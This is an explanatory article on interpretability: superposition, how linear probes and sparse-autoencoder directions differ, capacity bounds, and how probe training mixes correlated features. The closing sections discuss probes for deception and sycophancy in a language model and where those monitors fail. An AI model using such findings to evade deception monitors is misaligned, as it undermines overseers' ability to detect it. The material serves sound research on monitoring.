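# Why concept probes and sparse-autoencoder features differ under superposition

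## Features, directions and superposition

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks represent and compute internally. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and many properties of the input seem to correspond to directions in the space of such lists. Much of the work in interpretability consists of finding these directions, either with a probe, a simple classifier trained on examples that people have labelled, or with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the unlabelled lists themselves. The two methods can return different directions for what sounds like the same concept, so a result from one may not hold for the other. One major reason the directions differ is that a network may store more properties than its lists have entries.

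### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of numbers whose length is the layer's width. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, where directions and angles are defined.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers suppose the network represents, and it has a value for each input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as a function from texts to numbers. The value might be 1 if the text is a question and 0 otherwise, or a graded score for how positive the text sounds. A concept is a property that people have named and can label. The two need not match. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey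 of the field, point out that networks may represent things people have no words for, and a concept with a familiar name may be a blend of several features or absent from the network.

To call a feature a direction is to make a claim about how its value enters the activation. Each feature has a fixed representation vector, the direction that it adds when it is present, and the activation is the weighted sum

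activation = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zm·am

where z1 is the value of the first feature, a1 its representation vector, and so on up to the last of m features. A feature with value 0 adds nothing, and doubling a value doubles the contribution. The feature itself may depend on the text in a very complicated way; only the last step, from values to activation, has to be this simple. Researchers call the assumption the linear representation hypothesis. In its favour, simple classifiers do read many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction to an activation can change a model's output in the expected way. There are also counterexamples, such as features that occupy several dimensions at once, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

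To read a feature's value from an activation, one takes the activation's inner product with a second vector, the probe vector, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. The best probe vector for a feature is often not its representation vector. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". As an example with invented numbers, suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to a two-dimensional activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Using the "cat" representation vector (1, 0) as the probe gives a "cat" value of 1.6 instead of 1, because the two representation vectors overlap. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the "happy" vector, so it gives exactly 1 for this text and 0 for a happy text without a cat.

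### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if every feature needed its own, a layer of width 4,096 could hold at most 4,096 features. That seems too few for language. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, observe that a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Features for people, places, grammatical roles, tones of voice and kinds of programming error also help to predict the next word.

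A space can hold more features if their directions only need to be almost perpendicular. The number of directions that can all be within a fixed small tolerance of perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. Even with far more unit vectors than dimensions, a good arrangement keeps the typical overlap (inner product) between two of them near 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or an angle of about 89 degrees.

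In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as stored only if a single procedure can recover the value of each one to a stated accuracy.

Overlap causes interference, the false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another. In the example above, "happy" added 0.6 to the reading of "cat" along (1, 0). Interference can also be negative, so that one feature makes another look weaker than it is.

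Interference stays tolerable when the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. If a reading picks up 20 other active features, each with an overlap of 1/64 and a random sign, their contributions partly cancel and typically total about √20/64, or 0.07, against a true signal of 1. With 4,096 other active features, the typical interference would be about 1, as large as the signal. Features in language are plausibly sparse, since most tokens have nothing to do with any given person, place or topic. Garg and colleagues proved that under sparsity a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its width and still allow a linear reading of each, although the width required grows roughly with the square of the number active at once.

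### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is a single entry of the activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. This observation is robust. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, because with more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, but polysemanticity does not imply superposition.

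Suppose two features in two dimensions have the perpendicular representation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their vectors are still perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition must be defined by the angles between representation vectors, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Chan distinguishes this case from superposition by counting features. Some rotation aligns each feature with an axis if the features are perpendicular and no more numerous than the neurons, but no rotation can do this if the features outnumber the neurons.

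Features are more likely to line up with neurons in layers where the network applies a non-linear function to each entry of the activation vector separately, because the individual entries then matter to the computation. The residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a language model adds its output, has no such step, so its axes are not special and its features may point in any direction.

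A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that representation vectors overlap, because such neurons can also arise in other ways. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there, even though the layer had enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A network might also represent some things non-linearly, or memorise inputs in a dense code that has no meaningful features.

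### The toy models of 2022

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Since nobody knows the true features of a real network, the researchers invented their own. Each training input was a list of feature values, each of which was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed this list into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstructed it. To reconstruct the list, it used the same weights, transposed, added a constant to each output and replaced negative results with zero (a ReLU). Training penalised squared error, more heavily for features the researchers had marked as important. A second network without the ReLU served as a baseline.

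In one experiment, the network had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The baseline never stored more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

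An even smaller case, which Shi and colleagues work out exactly, shows why sparsity favors sharing a dimension. Suppose two features share a single dimension, and each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network could store only the first and always output 0 for the second, for an expected squared error of p. It could instead store the first as +1 and the second as −1, and use the ReLU to read positive numbers as the first and negative numbers as the second. This fails only when both features are present and cancel. That happens with probability p² and produces two errors, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. At p = 0.5, both methods have an error of 0.5, so sharing has no advantage.

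The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always appeared together tended to receive perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there was no room for that, and sometimes merged into a single direction, while those that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) later studied the model further in *Emergent phases of superposition*, training it with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on an average input. Layers above a critical width represented every feature, while narrower layers represented only some and dropped the rest. Superposition occurred both above and below the critical width, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of active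 features. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition occurs in trained language models. Liu and colleagues infer strong superposition from overlapping token vectors in the output layers of four open model families, whereas Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis that nobody has yet established for large models.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A researcher who uses a probe starts with a concept. She collects inputs with and without it, labels them, records the network's activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the labels. This gives her a probe vector, which is the direction along which the classifier reads the concept, and a score for how well those readings match the labels. A good score shows that the concept can be read from that layer, but not that the network uses this information or that the probe vector coincides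 with any direction the network adds to the activations.

A researcher can train an SAE without first choosing a concept. The SAE learns a set of directions and reconstructs each activation by combining a few of them. It has many units, called latents, each with an encoder vector that determines when the latent fires and a decoder vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The decoder vectors form the dictionary. Ideally, a decoder vector approximates the representation vector of some feature, and people examine the inputs on which the latent fires to work out what it represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The size of the dictionary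 does not show how many features the model has, because the researchers chose it in advance and about 65 per cent of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful case for comparing the two methods has a two-dimensional activation and three features, each worth 0 or 1. Their representation vectors have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart:

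a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.866), a3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

Elhage and colleagues identified this triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane. The inner product of any two of the vectors is −0.5, so reading along one feature's vector picks up negative interference from the other two. The three features can be active or inactive in eight combinations.

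| Features present | Activation |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.866) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.866) |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) |

The six activations with one or two features present form a regular hexagon around the origin. Any two features together produce the opposite of the third. For example, features 2 and 3 give (−1, 0), which is −a1. When all three are present, the first coordinates sum to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second to 0.866 − 0.866 = 0, so the activation is the same as for an input with no features. No method can separate these two cases from the activation alone. If the features occur independently, all three are present on one input in 8,000 when each is present on 5 per cent of inputs, and on one in eight when each is present on half.

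## Why a stored concept can be hard to read back

A network can store a feature along a fixed direction even when no linear probe can recover its value. Researchers have often treated storing and reading as a single property. For example, Elhage and colleagues wrote in their work on toy models that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where feature values enter the activation as a weighted sum of directions, from linear accessibility, where linear probes can recover those values. A layer with more features than dimensions can have linear representation without linear accessibility.

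### What a linear probe measures

Let zj be the value of feature j, aj its representation vector and bi the probe vector for feature i, and write ⟨b, a⟩ for the inner product of b and a. Because the activation is a weighted sum of representation vectors, its inner product with bi is a weighted sum too:

reading of feature i = z1⟨bi, a1⟩ + z2⟨bi, a2⟩ + … + zm⟨bi, am⟩ = Σj zj⟨bi, aj⟩

The term with j = i is the signal, and it equals zi if ⟨bi, ai⟩ = 1. The other terms are interference. Given a set of texts and a tolerance ε, Garg and colleagues count a feature as linearly recovered if the reading is within ε of the true value on every text.

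Two features can be easy to read even if their representation vectors overlap strongly, as long as each feature's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other's representation vector. This is because the formula contains no inner product between two representation vectors.

### A perfect probe that points elsewhere

In the earlier example, the probe vector (1, −0.75) read "cat" exactly and was unaffected by "happy", whose representation vector was (0.6, 0.8). In two dimensions, no other vector does both. But the probe vector has length 1.25, so its cosine with the "cat" representation vector (1, 0) is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

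For two features in a plane, the cosine between a feature's perfect probe vector and its representation vector equals the sine of the angle between the two representation vectors, so it falls as the features overlap more. If "cat" and "happy" had an inner product of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the perfect "cat" probe would have a cosine of only 0.44 with the "cat" vector.

An ideal sparse autoencoder trained on these activations would have a "cat" latent with the decoder vector (1, 0), but a perfect probe for the same feature would have a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with that vector. The probe vector corresponds more closely to the latent's encoder vector, which measures the activation. Garg and colleagues note that the difference between encoder and decoder vectors has caused confusion about which is a feature's "true" direction. On their account, a feature has one direction for storage and one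 for reading, and the two can differ.

They also construct an extreme case from a set of nearly perpendicular vectors, one for each feature. They add one long vector to all of them to get the representation vectors, and a different long vector to all of them to get the probe vectors. If the two long vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original vectors, the additions hardly change any inner product between a probe vector and a representation vector, so the readings stay accurate. Yet when the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, each feature's probe vector has a cosine of about 0.1 with its own representation vector, while any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9.

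A probe vector and a concept's vector can point in very different directions only if at least one of them is long. An exact reading requires ⟨bi, ai⟩ = 1, so the cosine between bi and ai is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. If both lengths are close to 1, the vectors must nearly coincide. A long probe vector amplifies any noise in the activation.

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe one channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first best extracts the brain signal, so the weights are (1, −1). Anyone who took large weights as a sign of where the signal comes from would place half of it in a channel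 that contains none, an error that could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues also convert a probe's weight vector into a representation vector by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data. For the perfect "cat" probe, the result is the "cat" direction if "cat" and "happy" are uncorrelated in the data. If happy texts mention cats unusually often, it also contains some of the "happy" vector.

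Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the direction that best detects a concept with the direction that the concept adds to the activations of trained image networks. They inserted concepts into images artificially, for instance by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and used the resulting change in activation as the true direction. They then estimated this direction from ordinary labelled examples, using either the weights of a linear classifier or the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, whereas the classifier weights separated the groups better. The concepts were simple and artificial, but the result matches the theory's prediction that the detecting direction differs from the one the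 concept adds.

### Detecting a feature without recovering its value

"Cat" and "happy" can both have perfect probes because each has its own dimension, but three features in a plane cannot all have one. In the triangle of the previous section, the representation vectors were a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and a3 = (−0.5, −0.866), so a reading along a1 is the first coordinate of the activation. The table gives this reading and a rescaled version of it for the seven combinations with at most two features present.

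| Features present | True value of feature 1 | Reading along a1 | 1/3 + 2/3 × reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |

A threshold of 0.25 on the reading along a1 classifies all seven combinations correctly, but no linear reading returns the exact values. The three representation vectors add up to zero, so their inner products with any probe vector also add up to zero and cannot be 1, 0 and 0. The rescaled reading in the last column has a maximum error of 1/3, the smallest possible for a linear reading with a constant added.

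A non-linear method can recover the values exactly if at most two features are present and no values are negative. The three vectors divide the plane into three sectors, and every activation lies in the sector between the vectors of the features that produced it. The method finds that sector, then solves two equations for the two values. Each sector has its own linear formula, so the method is non-linear only because it has to choose which formula to use.

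The threshold works only because the features here are either fully present or absent. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a boundary that is straight in terms of the concepts' values can become bent in the space of activations. The triangle example shows this. Suppose the features take graded values and the task is to decide whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. If feature 1 is at 0.6, the activation is (0.6, 0) when it is alone, (0.1, 0.866) when feature 2 is fully present, and (0.1, −0.866) when feature 3 is. If feature 1 is at 0.4 and alone, the activation is (0.4, 0), which lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points. Any straight line that puts those three points on one side puts the fourth there too, so no linear classifier can do this task, although the sector method can.

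The triangle also shows that the best probe vector depends on the data. If all three features vary equally and independently, a formula given by Shi and colleagues implies that the linear probe with the lowest average squared error for feature 1 points exactly along a1, because features 2 and 3 pull it equally to opposite sides. If feature 3 never occurs in the data, only feature 2 pulls on the probe, and the best probe turns by 30 degrees to become perpendicular to a2. The network has not changed, and feature 1 still adds a1 whenever it is present.

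### When a low score hides a stored feature

The gap between linear and non-linear reading is even larger for two features in one dimension. As before, the network stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, so the activation is z1 − z2. The features are independent, and each is present with probability p. Each feature then contributes half of the activation's variance, so the best linear estimate of either one explains exactly half of that feature's variance, no matter how small p is.

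A ReLU does much better than the linear estimate when the features are rare, since it errs only when both are present. Shi and colleagues show that it explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95 per cent at p = 0.05 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. But at p = 1/3 it is no better than the linear estimate, and at p = 0.5 it explains none of the variance.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe does not necessarily mean the feature is absent. The limit of one half applies to linear estimates of the feature's value. But a linear classifier that reports the first feature whenever the activation exceeds 0.5 makes the same few mistakes as the ReLU, so a researcher who measured classification accuracy would not notice the limit.

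In a wide layer, the two kinds of score can differ much more. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, another result in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that linear estimates explain, on average, at most d/m of each feature's variance, where d is the number of dimensions and m the number of features. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is 0.4 per cent. It is so low because a rare feature has very little variance to explain, while interference adds error to the reading on every input.

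Detection may still be feasible. Suppose each input activates 100 of the million features, each with value 1, and the features' representation vectors point in random directions. The typical interference in a reading is then √100/64, or about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. If the interference follows a bell curve, a threshold of 0.5 gives about seven false alarms for each correct detection, because so few inputs contain the feature. A threshold of 0.8 removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about a tenth of the true cases.

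### How many dimensions are enough

The width a layer needs for every feature to be read from it depends on k, the largest number of features that can be active at once, and on whether the readout must be linear.

With non-linear reading, a width of order k·log(m/k) is enough to recover all the feature values exactly whenever at most k of the m features are active. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It requires that the representation vectors be suitably arranged, as random directions are with high probability, and that the decoder know these vectors. One such decoder picks, from all the lists of feature values that would produce the given activation, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

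Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs a width of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) and that a width of order k²·log m is enough. These bounds assume that feature values lie between −1 and 1, that the tolerance ε is fixed, and that a single set of probe vectors must be accurate for every feature whenever at most k features are active. Reading linearly therefore makes the required width grow about quadratically with k instead of linearly.

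Barin-Pacela and colleagues evaluate these formulas for a million features (m) with 100 active at once (k). k·log(m/k) is then about 920, and (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is about 20,000. They observe that a typical layer width of 4,096 is well above the first number and far below the second.

The comparison illustrates the difference in growth, but it does not show that linear reading fails in a layer of that size. Both formulas omit constant factors, which could change either number substantially. The theorem on linear reading also does not cover this example, because it requires the tolerance ε to exceed k^1.5·√5/√m. For a million features and 100 active ones, this threshold is 2.24, which is too large to be useful for values between −1 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.5, the theorem covers at most 36 active features. With its constants included, the explicit construction behind the upper bound would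 need about 2.2 million dimensions for 100 active features at a tolerance of 0.5, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

### Where the square comes from

To prove the upper bound, we choose the representation vectors at random and use each one as its own probe vector. In the worst case, k active features all push a reading in the same direction, so each overlap must be below ε/k to keep their total contribution below ε. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. Making 1/√d as small as ε/k takes a width of about k²/ε², and a further factor of log m ensures that every pair of features meets this limit.

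Proving that no cleverer method would work is harder, because probe vectors may differ from representation vectors, and the vectors within each set may be highly correlated. Garg and colleagues consider the table of all inner products ⟨bi, aj⟩, with a row for each probe and a column for each feature. Accurate readings require entries near 1 on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere, so the table must be close to the identity matrix. Because the vectors have d coordinates, the table's rank, the number of its linearly independent rows, is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table this close to the identity must have high rank. If d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/k in absolute value.

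A single large entry would do little damage, but the same argument applies to every sufficiently large group of features, so each such group contains a pair in which one feature interferes noticeably with the reading of the other. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then shows that there are so many of these pairs that some probe receives large interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction. An input with exactly those k features active, and without the feature the probe is meant to detect, makes the reading wrong by more than ε.

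Allowing a threshold does not change the growth. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for binary features, where a probe only has to tell whether a feature is present. Adding a constant and a function such as a ReLU doesn't help either, because such functions never reverse the order of two readings. Sparse autoencoders usually have encoders of this kind, which take one linear reading per latent and pass it through a simple non-linear function. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) argues that standard SAEs therefore share the limits of linear reading, while decoders that refine their estimate over several steps can exceed them.

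### Typical combinations of features

In the proof, the probe fails on an input constructed to combine k features whose interference has the same sign. Such a combination may never occur in real text. With random signs, the interference from k features totals only about √k/√d, so keeping it below ε takes a width proportional to k instead of k².

Vompa turns this observation into a guarantee. Fix which features are active, at most k of them, and then draw all the representation vectors at random. Each vector again serves as its own probe. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least

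(2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

For a million features, 100 of them active, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent failure probability, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 2.2 million for the random construction that has to work for every combination. A layer of width 4,096 has a guarantee for up to 26 active features, compared with four for the worst-case construction at the same tolerance. These widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. Vompa's result also allows for noise in the activation, though the amount it tolerates shrinks slowly as the number of features grows.

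Vompa tested the theory in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 total features and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. An estimate based on the bell curve came close to the observed failure rate in settings where failures were rare.

Vompa's result is consistent with the quadratic bound because Garg and colleagues require one arrangement of vectors to work for all combinations, while Vompa shows that any one combination works in nearly all random arrangements. So in a typical random arrangement, nearly all combinations can be read accurately, but a few may fail badly, and Vompa's guarantee does not specify which ones.

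It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to language models. It depends on the directions being random and unrelated to feature values, but training arranges features partly by which ones occur together. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative and gives an example of how learned directions might matter. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may have similar directions, in which case each strengthens the reading of the other. In a text about Christmas in July, the reading of "Christmas" would lack that support. A linear probe could then be accurate on ordinary texts but fail on unusual combinations, even though the network stores each feature the same way in both.

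## Training a probe on labelled examples, and how it misses or mixes concepts

A linear probe learns its direction from its training examples, so the features that occur together in those examples affect which combinations it later gets wrong. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers on the layers of two image networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, to see how well each layer separated the image classes. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. They trained a classifier to separate pictures of stripes, for example, from random pictures, took its direction, and measured how a small step along that direction changed the network's output.

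### From a concept to a set of activations

The researcher first needs a rule for which inputs count as examples of the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it agreed with a false claim by the user. Replies that agreed with a true claim or corrected a false one were negative examples.

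She then collects positive and negative examples, ideally in matched pairs that differ only in the concept. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true statements, cut the last five words off each, and placed each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to render the same street scene with and without a pedestrian. Exact matching is not always possible. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes pairs matched only loosely in situation and not at all in wording, so many other features could also differ between the groups.

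A common way to choose the layer is to fit a quick probe at every layer and pick the layer whose probe does best on training examples left out of the fit. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy this way. The choice of layer can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. When Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes to tell which of a nearby truck's blinkers was on, accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to about 90 per cent of the way between chance and perfection within one or two layers.

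The choice of tokens matters too, because some tokens reveal the label. The instruction in the deception data contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so Bajwa and Poesio used only the tokens of the truncated statement, which are identical in both members of a pair.

A probe needs one vector per example, but an example usually has many tokens. Researchers can use the last token, average all of them, or train a weighted average along with the probe (attention pooling). Averaging can erase a concept. When Theodoridis and colleagues probed the image-processing part of their models, they could hardly read the blinker from an average over the whole picture. When they averaged the left and right halves separately, the score for one model was about 85 per cent of the way from chance to perfect at a distance of five metres.

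After fitting the probe, the researcher tests it on new examples. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every positive example scores above every negative one, and it does not depend on a threshold.

### Two ways to fit the probe

The simplest way to fit a probe is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the positive ones. The difference is the probe vector, and a natural threshold is halfway between the two groups' mean readings. Logistic regression instead starts with arbitrary weights, converts each reading into a probability, and adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

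Logistic regression generally detects a concept better than the mean difference does. It uses all the training activations, whereas the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two groups (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). It can therefore find a better boundary when the groups are irregularly spread.

Pahde and colleagues found that, in image networks, the mean difference comes closer to the direction the concept adds. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean difference maximises the squared correlation between reading and label multiplied by the variance of the activations along the direction. A least-squares probe maximises only the correlation, so the activations may hardly vary along its direction.

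Fel and colleagues also tested this difference by training a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, with a penalty for using the background. In the training pictures, every landbird stood on land and every waterbird on water. When they defined the background direction as the mean difference, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background exceeded 94 per cent. With the least-squares direction, it was 61 to 63 per cent, because the penalty did not stop the classifier from using the background along other directions.

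### What the mean difference contains

Because an activation is a weighted sum of representation vectors, the mean activation of a group is the same sum with each feature's value replaced by its average in that group. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

mean difference = Σj (average zj among positives − average zj among negatives)·aj

A feature with the same average in both groups contributes nothing to the result. If the label matches feature 1 and every other feature is balanced, the result points exactly along a1, however much the representation vectors overlap. But a feature that is more common among the positives adds some of its own vector, and one more common among the negatives subtracts some of its vector.

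Small imbalances also arise by chance, and in superposition many features contribute to them. Suppose again that each input activates 100 of a million features, each with value 1 and a random direction, and that only one is related to the label. With n examples per group, the chance imbalances in the other features add up to a vector of length about √(200/n). For 100 examples per group, this length is 1.4, which is longer than the concept's own vector, and the cosine between the mean difference and a1 is only about 0.58. For 5,000 per group, the number in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the cosine is about 0.98. Matched pairs avoid the problem because a feature with the same value in both members cancels exactly.

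Even a mean difference that points exactly along a1 picks up interference. Take "cat" and "happy" again, with representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let each be present in half of the texts, independently of the other. The mean difference for "cat" is then (1, 0), along which "happy" interferes. To cancel this, one multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates of the activation vary together:

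covariance = 0.25 × [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

inverse covariance × (1, 0) is proportional to (1, −0.75)

The result is the perfect "cat" probe. Multiplying by the inverse makes the probe less sensitive to directions in which the activations vary for reasons other than "cat", in this case "happy". The least-squares probe always has this form, and logistic regression often cancels interference in a similar way without computing the matrix.

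In d dimensions, a probe vector can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent directions. With more features than that, the weighting reduces the interference that matters most in the training data but leaves some of the rest. The matrix is also hard to estimate, because for a layer of width 4,096 it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* therefore corrects its probes only within the 200 directions of greatest variance. It uses the corrected vectors to measure accuracy and the plain mean differences to trace how the network builds up a concept.

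### How superposition turns a correlation into an error

The triangle of three features in a plane shows what happens when the groups are not balanced. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for feature 1. Of her positive examples, 60 per cent contain feature 1 alone and 40 per cent contain features 1 and 2. Of her negative examples, 60 per cent contain none of the features and 40 per cent contain feature 3 alone. The averages of the three features then differ by 1, 0.4 and −0.4, so the mean difference is

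a1 + 0.4·a2 − 0.4·a3 = (1, 0.693)

This vector has a cosine of 0.82 with a1 and 0.90 with −a3, the direction of "feature 3 absent", so the probe meant to detect feature 1 is aligned more closely with the absence of feature 3. The table compares its readings with those of a probe trained on the same labels in a network with three dimensions and perpendicular representation vectors.

| Features present | In the training data | Reading in the triangle | Reading with perpendicular vectors |
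|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | yes | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| none | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | −1.10 | −0.40 |
| 2 | no | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | no | −1.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | no | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Midpoint threshold | | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Both probes classify all the training data correctly. But in the triangle, the probe misses feature 1 whenever feature 3 is also present. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because an input with no features has a higher reading (0) than an input with features 1 and 3 (−0.10). The probe for perpendicular vectors also contains 0.4 of a2 and −0.4 of a3, so it is just as mixed, but it classifies every combination correctly.

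When the vectors are perpendicular, feature 3 lowers the reading by 0.4, the amount the imbalance put into the probe. In the triangle, it lowers the reading by 1.1, because its overlap with a1 subtracts another 0.5 and its overlap with the a2 part subtracts another 0.2.

A weaker correlation would also have caused misses in the triangle. Suppose the share in both groups is q instead of 40 per cent. The perpendicular probe detects features 1 and 3 together as long as q is below one half. In the triangle, the probe with the midpoint threshold misses this combination whenever q is above zero, and no threshold works once q exceeds one third.

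Other ways of fitting a probe to the same examples give different directions. Weighting by the inverse covariance gives (1, 0.231), which has a cosine of 0.97 with a1. Its reading for features 1 and 3 together is 0.30, exactly at the midpoint threshold. Any threshold between 0 and 0.30 classifies all seven combinations correctly. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches (1, 0.577), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Its reading for features 1 and 3 together is 0, the same as for an input without features, so it misses this combination at any useful threshold. With a very strong penalty, logistic regression approaches the mean difference, which also misses this combination.

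### Labels that do not match a readable feature

A real network may have no feature that matches the label exactly, as one did in the triangle. The mean difference then combines whatever features differ between the groups, and the probe works only where those features still accompany the label. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to recognise true statements failed after simple changes to the statements, such as negation. Those probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the training data.

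The label may also cover several features. Suppose 80 per cent of the positives contain feature A, the other 20 per cent contain feature B, and the negatives contain neither. Even if the two representation vectors are perpendicular, the mean difference is 0.8 times A's vector plus 0.2 times B's, and the midpoint threshold is 0.34. Inputs with B score only 0.2, so the probe misses all of them but is still 90 per cent accurate on balanced data.

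"Deception" may be a label of this kind. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on a set where honest and deceptive examples had identical answers, and only the described situation determined whether an answer was a lie. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95. On a role-playing set where the answers themselves differed, the best probe reached only 0.71. The model might represent the intention to deceive separately from the content of a lie, but the second set differed more from the training data overall, which could also explain the lower score.

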